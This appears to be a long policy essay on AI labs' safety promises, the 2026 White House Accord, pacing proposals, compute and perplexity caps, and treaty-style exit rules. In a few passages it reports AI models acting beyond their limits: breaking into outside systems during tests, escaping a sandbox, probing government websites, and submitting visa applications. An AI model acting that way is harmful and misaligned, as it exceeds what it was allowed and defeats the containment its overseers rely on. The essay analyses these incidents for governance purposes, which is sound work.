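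The promise not to build or release a model that is too dangerous is much harder to assess. Each company defines its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them and can rewrite them later. Labs do sometimes hold a model back. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new one over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". But rivals cannot tell from a halt whether the lab was keeping a promise or would have stopped anyway.

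Thresholds have had more visible effects when crossing one required stronger safeguards rather than a halt. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone making biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies still released their models, so keeping these promises involved some expense and inconvenience but did not make them fall behind their rivals. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some employees who already had access to systems that handled the model weights.

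### Late and missing model reports

Faster releases in the spring and summer of 2025 repeatedly tested the labs' 2023 promise to publish a report on each significant new model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. In *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Zeff quotes Google as saying that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

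OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report. A spokesperson said the model did not need one because it was "not a frontier model", Wiggers reported in *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a report either, and published one in late August. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the launch in public. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was then an adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It had not yet published the results.

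Google's and OpenAI's replies each depend on a term that the promise left undefined. The White House text covered "public releases" of models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". If "current" meant July 2023, GPT-4.1 was very probably covered, because OpenAI's models had improved a great deal since then. If the frontier moves with each new model, a lab can exclude any model that is not its best. The text also left unclear whether a model counts as released if the public can use it but the company calls it experimental. An outside body with the power to interpret these terms could have settled both disputes in a few days.

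xAI had less to argue about, because it was not one of the sixteen companies that made the White House commitments. It had signed only the Seoul ones, which call for openness about how a company is carrying out its framework but do not require a report on the day of release. Two labs can therefore behave in the same way while only one of them breaks a promise.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades companies on their overall safety practices. The December 2025 edition assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including xAI and Meta, a D or D minus. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI that might exceed human abilities. The grades reflect a panel's judgement of each company's practices, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still get a D. The institute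 also campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, and labs may suspect that its standards reflect that aim.

### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework under which it "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

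Some critics saw this clause as permission to join a race to the bottom. If a careless lab released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own to just above that lab's level. If the careless lab had adopted the same clause, it could not use OpenAI's reduction as a reason to go lower still, because OpenAI's safeguards would remain stronger, so the two labs' reductions would not keep triggering each other. However, the least careful lab would still set the level for everyone else, and each further cut it made would let the others follow.

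In the payoff model, the clause raises S, the payoff to a lab that shows restraint while its rival races, because the lab no longer bears the full disadvantage of its caution. It may also lower T, the rival's gain from racing alone. Both changes make mutual restraint easier to reach. The clause's weakness is that OpenAI alone decides whether a rival's system is high-risk and whether its safeguards are comparable. A rival that disagreed would think OpenAI was using the clause as a pretext to lower its safeguards, and might lower its own in response.

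Google DeepMind had taken a similar position two months earlier. In its revised framework, the company recommended some safeguards to the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it released a new version of its framework without an earlier promise to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced the safeguards the framework required. That promise had been in the first version, published in September 2023, and bound Anthropic regardless of what anyone else did.

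Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research at the frontier. In *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Perrigo quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw no sense in such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped in 2023.

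The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. It requires Anthropic to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Perrigo he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm.

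Anthropic had in effect replaced one very demanding promise with several less demanding ones that outsiders can check more easily. Outsiders can see whether a risk report appears within six months, but they cannot observe whether the company's leaders believe that they are ahead. Few labs would admit to having a clear lead if it obliged them to slow down.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February change as part of their case. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They ranged from safety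 researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should have done. Hendrycks's past work for xAI gives Anthropic's supporters a reason to question the Center's neutrality.

The charge of inconsistency is accurate, but it does not show that Anthropic acted in bad faith. A lab that had never meant to pause would drop the promise, but so would a sincere lab in a stag hunt once it had lost hope that its rivals would stop. Either way, Anthropic's rivals have watched it delete its best-known safety promise by editing its own document. They are likely to want any future promise in a form that Anthropic cannot change alone, and Anthropic has just as much reason to ask the same of OpenAI.

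Labs still make unilateral promises. Seven months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic offered to admit embedded evaluators, but this offer does not require it to give up a lead.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The six leaders were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in both 2023 and 2024, attended but did not sign.

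*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg proposed the Accord at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it. If so, he wrote the light-touch alternative to a federal standards body that he had reportedly helped defeat. Companies are more likely to sign terms that one of them has written, but those terms are also less likely to require anything the companies would find difficult.

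The text takes up about a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- **Controls on the models.** The company monitors their capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not break into computer systems.
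- **An internal team.** It checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** It assesses the controls independently.
- **A committee of independent directors.** It receives reports from all the others and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

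The part about breaking into computer systems responded to incidents the labs had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into systems. If that is right, people at OpenAI had noticed the danger, but nobody could make the executives listen. The board committee is the only one of the four layers that might do so, and the failure of OpenAI's directors to control their chief executive in 2023 is a reason to doubt that it would.

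Opinions of the Accord differed. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. They also quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubted it was wise to put "so much faith in self-policing".

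The government did set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow the matter. The task force adopted a charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Its chair, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, helps run a working group on the Accord. Another of its leaders is building a system for labs to give early warning of breaches and hacks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

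The task force's first case came before its first official meeting. An Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders then warned all AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". They did not discuss any new rules at the meeting, so the warning carried no stated penalty. A lab might still take it seriously, having seen the Pentagon declare Anthropic a supply chain risk after a failed negotiation. But improvised penalties are a poor basis for an agreement between rivals, because no lab can predict when officials will impose them or on whom.

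The Accord had no deadlines for two months, until the task force and the six companies agreed on some on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to Stan.

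These dates are progress, but they apply to the easiest parts of the work. No date exists for finishing an audit or for putting all the safeguards into practice. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the White House described the measures as things the companies "will aim" to do, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" where the new controls are supposed to monitor the models. This vague wording could cause the same kind of dispute that "experimental" and "frontier" did in 2025. The deadlines are also in an odd order, because each company must hire an auditor a month before it must have standards to audit.

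Faisal reports that the signers have also agreed to deal with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum instead of separately. This is the most concrete sign so far that they are acting as a group under the Accord. The deadlines had not arrived by 6 December 2026, so nobody can yet say whether the signers will comply.

Companies have continued to make new promises. By 10 November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, an initiative of President Emmanuel Macron, and promised mechanisms for shutting down AI systems. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked effective enforcement.

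### Which features went with compliance

The table compares the main promises. "Outside checker" here means someone independent of the company whose job is to judge whether it kept the promise.

| Promise | Date | Named output | Outside checker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up or join a safety forum (White House, 2023) | None | A forum | None | Four companies founded one within a week |
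| Protect model weights (White House, 2023) | None | None | None | Average score of 17 percent for public evidence |
| Report on significant new models (White House, 2023) | None stated | A report | None | Google late; OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | February 2025 | A framework | None | 12 of 20 signers by March 2025 |
| Not build or release models above a risk threshold (Seoul, 2024) | None | None | None | Outsiders cannot tell |
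| Revise the draft framework (xAI, 2025) | May 2025 | A framework | None | More than three months late |
| Pause training if safeguards fall behind (Anthropic, 2023) | None | None | None | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| Hire an external auditor (Accord, 2026) | 31 December 2026 | A signed auditor | None | Not yet due |

The labs most often kept promises to produce something specific, such as a forum, a framework or a report, because outsiders could check whether it existed and question a company that had not produced it. Deadlines helped less than one might expect. Eight of the Seoul signers had published nothing by the month after the deadline, and xAI missed a date it had set itself. But a deadline does make a lapse undeniable. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework in October 2024, it reported that it had completed one set of tests three days late.

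In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the research team never received anything close to that share. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. Although the promise named a specific share, outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping it because they could not see how the company divided up its chips.

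The record cannot show whether outside checkers improve compliance, because none of these promises had one. Under the Accord, an auditor will assess a company's controls, but nobody independent will judge whether the company has kept the Accord itself. The case for such a checker has to rest on the theory of detection and on experience in other fields.

Even the pattern for named outputs is weak evidence. The table has only eight promises, largely from the same companies, and one is not yet due. Researchers who score companies on public evidence will also tend to give higher marks for promises to publish something. The most serious problem is that the promises with named outputs also required little sacrifice. A few employees can write a framework in some months, whereas a lab that pauses could lose its position in the market. Anthropic's promise to pause may have failed because it had no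 date or checker, or because no wording could have made it worth keeping while rivals carried on. The labs have not yet made a joint promise that requires a large sacrifice and is easy to check, so we can't tell from their record which explanation is right.

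## Choosing what to promise, when it takes effect and how it ends

Anyone drafting the first agreement that requires a real sacrifice from rival labs needs to start by deciding what the labs will promise. That choice determines how much the other signers can see and how easily a lab can comply on paper while carrying on as before.

### What outsiders can see of each duty

| Duty | What an outsider can observe | How a lab can keep the letter and miss the aim |
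|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | The reports that a lab files, and any harm to third parties | Define "incident" narrowly; report late or vaguely |
| Run common tests | That a test took place, and the score if an outsider ran it | Submit a weaker version of the model; train it on the test |
| Delay release | The date on which customers get the model | Use the model inside the company in the meantime |
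| Cap training compute | Chip purchases, data centres and power use | Get more out of each calculation; shift work to a stage the cap ignores |
| Limit how far AI automates AI research | Almost nothing without internal records | Relabel the research; have a person approve the AI's work unread |

Outsiders sometimes discover incidents. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Separately, the evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI had not confirmed Transluce's claim. Outsiders would not see an accident confined to a lab's own computers. The reporting deadline should run from the moment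 any employee learns of an incident, because a deadline that runs from the end of the company's review lets the company choose the date.

Delaying release is easier for outsiders to observe than the other duties that demand a sacrifice, but it may not slow the race, because the lab's own researchers can use the unreleased model to build the next one.

Compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easier to measure than the model's ability. But if better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year, a lab under a fixed compute cap can still double its effective training power every year. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this objection, saying that efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration.

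The labs could instead promise a minimum share of compute for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that moves compute from customers to safety work, mostly early on. The chance of catastrophe in the model falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. Cutting capability research as well lowers these figures by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results. A lab could also call capability work "safety" to meet its promise. Outsiders did not know enough about OpenAI's chips to check its earlier promise to give safety research a fifth of its compute.

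A limit on automated research would most directly address the danger that worries the labs most, but this research is also the hardest for outsiders to observe. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help other companies achieve the same acceleration. A rival would therefore have to accept the estimate largely on METR's word.

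### Pausing when a test finds danger

Some duties apply all the time, while others need a trigger, a measurable event that brings them into force. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose a scheme whose trigger is any frontier model's failure in a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. It has five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
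3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which can be stricter than the one that set off the pause.

If a lab would pause alone after finding a danger, it has a reason not to look hard for one. Under this scheme its rivals stop too, which weakens that reason. The four versions differ in who carries out each step.

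| Step | Voluntary pausing | Pausing agreement | Mutual auditor | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who tests | Developers, outsiders or both | An outside auditor | One auditor for all | An outside auditor |
| 2. Who makes the developer pause | Nobody, apart from public pressure | The other signers | The auditor | The regulator |
| 3. Who tells the rivals | The developer, by publishing its results | The developer, directly | The auditor | The regulator |
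| 4. Who investigates | The developer, outsiders or both | The developer, outsiders or both | The auditor, with the developer's help | The auditor, under the regulator |
| 5. Who decides when to resume | Each developer for itself | The signers together | The auditor | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing needs no contract and can be adapted quickly, but a developer that runs its own tests can design them so that its models stay below the threshold that would trigger a pause. Alaga and Schuett regard it only as a stopgap.

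In a pausing agreement, the labs sign a contract with penalties, and an independent arbitrator settles disputes. A lab could still pay the penalty and keep training. The labs could also sign separate contracts with a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which might ease the worry about competition law.

With a mutual auditor, every lab lets the same organisation test its models, warn the others and decide when work may resume. Alaga and Schuett consider this the most promising balance between what would be good for society and what labs might accept. But it would give one outsider the power to cost a lab billions of dollars. If each lab hires its own auditor instead, a lab that has fallen behind might even want to trigger a pause so it can catch up. This would be easiest if its own models were too weak to count as "similar" to the one that failed, and the paper leaves the definition of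 "similar" open.

A legal requirement covers labs that would never sign an agreement and lets a regulator investigate and fine them, but it takes the longest to obtain.

### Amodei's plan and the waiting period

Amodei's proposals don't depend on a failed test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that the other leaders endorsed on 12 September, sets out three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab admits outside assessors who verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
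- **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The labs do not have to take the steps strictly in order. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability, and to use that time to make them reliably do what people intend.

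Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turns the plan into five principles for legislation:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses each new frontier model when it starts to train the model or use it internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or testers that they license examine the models, and the government can block a release or an internal training run.
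3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires every frontier lab to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a lab may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
5. **Pacing.** An agency blocks models that reach certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security.

Anthropic also announced steps of its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. It has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing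 2.0'*. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic can end them without breaking a promise.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the period Amodei wants in law. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the difference to commercial pressure. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that a runaway process might take six more generations of models, so six waits would delay it by at most 84 days.

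Two estimates suggest that a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, would delay advanced AI by a few months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. It estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model, but research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, gets similar results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

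In Lifland's model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks delays progress by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The postponement is far more visible than a 14-day wait and may well hurt Anthropic more, but it slows progress much less if other research continues. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement adds little confidence in either.

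### How to measure a speed limit

A waiting period is easy to count once everyone knows when it starts and which models it covers. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) offers a draft rule. A lab gives an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies one exact version of a model without revealing its contents. The lab may then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

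The draft covers a family of models as soon as one version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. If the rule instead compared each version with the one just before it, a lab could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none large enough to trigger it. The draft also lets the auditor release one named version early in an emergency, solely to deal with a specific incident.

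The hash shows when a lab filed a version but not what its researchers did with it afterwards. Anthropic's pledge is even harder to check, because it depends on the purpose of the research. A new model could spend its first two weeks writing software for the safety team, and the capability team could use the same software. The labs would need to agree which kinds of work the rule allows and let an evaluator inspect records of how the model was used.

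Amodei's fifth principle needs a measure of ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests one that all labs could share. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N pieces that actually came next, its loss and perplexity are

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Each lab could promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a better model has a lower perplexity. A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces.

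O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that perplexity changes with the test text and with how a model splits text into pieces. The labs can fix much of this by measuring loss per character on the same text, if none of them has trained on it. His more serious objection is that perplexity cannot show what a model will do when someone gives it access to other computer systems.

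Perplexity also doesn't capture everything a lab does to improve a model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that the loss from pretraining does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab that had reached the limit could put more effort into that stage. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) uses models that anyone can download to estimate how much this matters. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of ability rose 52 percent as fast as at the open frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading labs' models behave similarly, which Ivanov does not assume, a cap on perplexity would at best roughly halve the pace of progress.

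Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on research compute because thresholds reward a lab for making its models safer, as Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* explains. Lifland prefers caps. Caps have an advantage for rivals who distrust each other, because counting chips leaves less room for argument than judging whether safety has kept up with capability. An agreement could also combine a cap with perplexity and test scores, so that a lab would have to evade several measures at once.

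### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry write these rules. He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He adds that banks admit resident supervisors because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. Without similar government enforcement, he expects the AI industry to capture its monitors.

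Anthropic's deletion of its promise to pause supports the charge that it revises inconvenient rules. The November essay partly answers this objection by calling for an agency that could stop a training run, but until such an agency exists, Anthropic chooses its own number of days. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), dated the same day, favours limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that it does not say who would enforce these limits. Yet OpenAI had written in its blueprint for a federal framework that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab".

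Karpf's argument is a good reason to prefer law to a private agreement, but a weaker reason to have no agreement while waiting for the law. The labs can reduce the conflict of interest by letting someone else set the thresholds and the length of any wait. They can also agree that stricter legislation overrides the contract. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and as not wanting compliance to shield companies from liability. Both conditions would also suit a contract between labs.

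### Promises that wait for others

A conditional commitment binds a lab only once named others have made or kept the same promise, so the lab doesn't risk slowing down alone. But if each of two labs promises to slow down after the other has, both can keep their word without ever slowing down. Each should instead sign a promise and leave it with a neutral party, who puts all the promises into effect at the same time.

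Labs can also set different conditions for slowing down. Suppose that, of five labs, A will slow down if one other does, B and C if two others do, D only if all four others do, and E never. A, B and C can then bind themselves, while D stays out because E does. If D needed only three others, it would join them. A neutral party could collect these conditions privately and announce the largest group whose conditions are all met, so that no lab has to reveal its willingness to the others before it knows they share it.

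If an agreement takes effect only once particular labs have signed, each of those labs has a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 listed states have ratified it, and some never have. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change instead needed 55 parties, including developed countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions, and it took effect in 2005 without the United States. A pacing agreement that required SpaceXAI's signature would let Musk block it, while one that didn't require it could leave the signers exposed to a strong competitor. A capability threshold would avoid naming any lab. For example, the agreement could take effect when no lab outside it is within six months of its members' capabilities.

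Public statements have so far been much looser. When Altman raised the idea of a coordinated pause with his staff in September, he named no condition that would oblige OpenAI to act. Siddiqui (2026) also covered his remarks in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains an older conditional promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In principle, such a promise makes a race less dangerous, because the lab in second place no longer has to cut corners to catch up. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is. Altman would have to judge that Amodei or Musk deserved his company's help, and every month of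 delay would benefit OpenAI. An enforceable version would let an outside panel apply the test and would specify the assistance in advance, such as a set amount of compute.

### Steps taken in the hope of an answer

Rivals can also restrain themselves without signing anything. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all of its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and overseas bases, and invited the Soviet Union to respond. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two sides withdrew thousands of weapons without years of negotiation. But they did not agree on any inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of not completing its cuts.

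The psychologist Charles Osgood had recommended this approach in 1962. One side announces a limited step, takes it whatever the other side says, and invites a matching step that it can observe. It keeps taking such steps for a considerable time even if the other side does not respond, but the size and risk of later steps depend on the response.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed their training, though not in this way. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated system it was running in. OpenAI paused again in September after the incidents on government websites, and said it would resume only when "confident" that it had additional safeguards. Amodei said Anthropic's postponement in November did not follow an incident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,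 calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" for labs that are rarely more than a few months apart.

A rival would struggle to read these pauses as offers. OpenAI had its own reasons to stop after an accident, and in September it was so short of compute that it closed its most expensive consumer plan to new customers. Neither company said what it wanted the other to do in return or how long it would wait for an answer. A lab can also restart training almost immediately, whereas returning warheads to ships takes time and is hard to hide.

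The exchange of perplexity figures came closer to Osgood's method. Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements on 22 November, acknowledging that they showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. Twelve days later Kaplan published Anthropic's, saying that he was "responding in kind". Each disclosure put its lab at some disadvantage and was immediately visible to the other, although neither lab could verify the other's figures. The labs could next take slightly more demanding steps, such as measuring the same text under an auditor's supervision, then adopting the same 14-day wait.

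### Leaving, suspending and expiring

Labs whose participation is needed may refuse to join an agreement they can't leave, but the agreement is worth little if leaving is easy. Arms-control treaties usually require notice before withdrawal. A state can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after three months' notice, and either party could leave the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles after six months' notice. North Korea gave notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. When it decided to leave in 2003, it declared that only one day of the notice period remained. An agreement between labs should therefore state that a lab that withdraws or suspends its notice must give the full period again if it later decides to leave.

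A long notice period is useful when a lab leaves for its own reasons, because the others can prepare while that lab is still bound. It is harmful when a lab leaves because a rival has cheated. In the payoff model, early detection helps only if the honest lab can respond, and it can't if it must hold back for another 90 days. The contract should therefore require several months' notice to leave without cause, but very little to suspend commitments after a breach.

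If a lab can suspend its duties on suspicion alone, it can escape the agreement by accusing its rival of a breach. The United States suspended its duties under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in February 2019, accusing Russia of a breach that Russia denied. Russia then suspended its own duties, and the treaty ended that August. To limit this risk, an agreement between labs could let the accuser suspend only the duty in dispute, for perhaps 14 days, while an arbitrator examines the evidence. If the arbitrator finds no breach, the duty resumes and the accuser pays the costs. Both labs should keep reporting incidents throughout, since they need those reports most when relations are bad.

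The agreement also needs a way to end. A fixed final date is risky if a lab can gain by cheating, because nobody can punish a breach in the last period. Each lab then expects the others to cheat at the end, so it has less reason to comply in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Automatic renewal avoids this, with a review every six months and a right to withdraw after giving notice. The limits themselves can expire when an independent body finds that safety has reached an agreed standard.

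### How much delay a nine-month lead can buy

Labs outside the agreement limit how long its members will hold back. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Meta and SpaceXAI may be much closer behind, and nothing obliges either to join.

Suppose three labs sign and the nearest outsider is nine months of full-speed work behind. If the signers work at half speed and the outsider does not slow down, the lead shrinks by half a month's work each month and disappears after 18 months. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 36 months. In both cases, when the lead runs out, the signers are nine months behind where they would have been at full speed.

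The signers cannot safely use all nine units. Suppose the outsider starts working at one and a half times its former speed. The signers need two months to notice and another to agree to resume, and the gap closes by one unit in each of those months. They must therefore keep three units in reserve, even if they can match the outsider's new speed once they resume.

| Lead over the nearest outsider | Reserve | Delay the signers can accept | How long they can work at half speed |
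|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 9 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 9 months | 18 months |

The signers can accept the four-month delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait if their lead is nine months, but not if it is six. The signers' leads will also differ from one another. If the leading signer is nine months ahead of the outsider and the third signer only six, the third can accept half as much delay and will want to leave first. A lab that fears losing control of AI more than losing its lead might give up some of the reserve.

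Outsiders may slow down when the signers do, because they copy published methods and train on the outputs of the leaders' models. If a third of an outsider's progress came from copying, half speed among the signers would eventually reduce the outsider's speed to five-sixths. The gap would then close by a third of a unit a month, and a gap of six units would allow nine months of delay instead of six. But the outsider would not slow down right away, since an outsider nine months behind still has nine months of the signers' earlier work to copy. Customers and researchers who leave the signers could also speed up the outsider.

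None of these cases provides the year or two that Amodei wants. He would protect the lead by restricting chip exports to China while also seeking an agreement with its government. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, and so probably requires China's participation. The signers can test the easier part of this disagreement by trying to recruit the nearest American company outside the agreement. If SpaceXAI or Meta is only two months behind and refuses to join, the three labs' lead is shorter than the reserve, and they have no time for delay.

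## How arms-control inspectors check a rival's declarations

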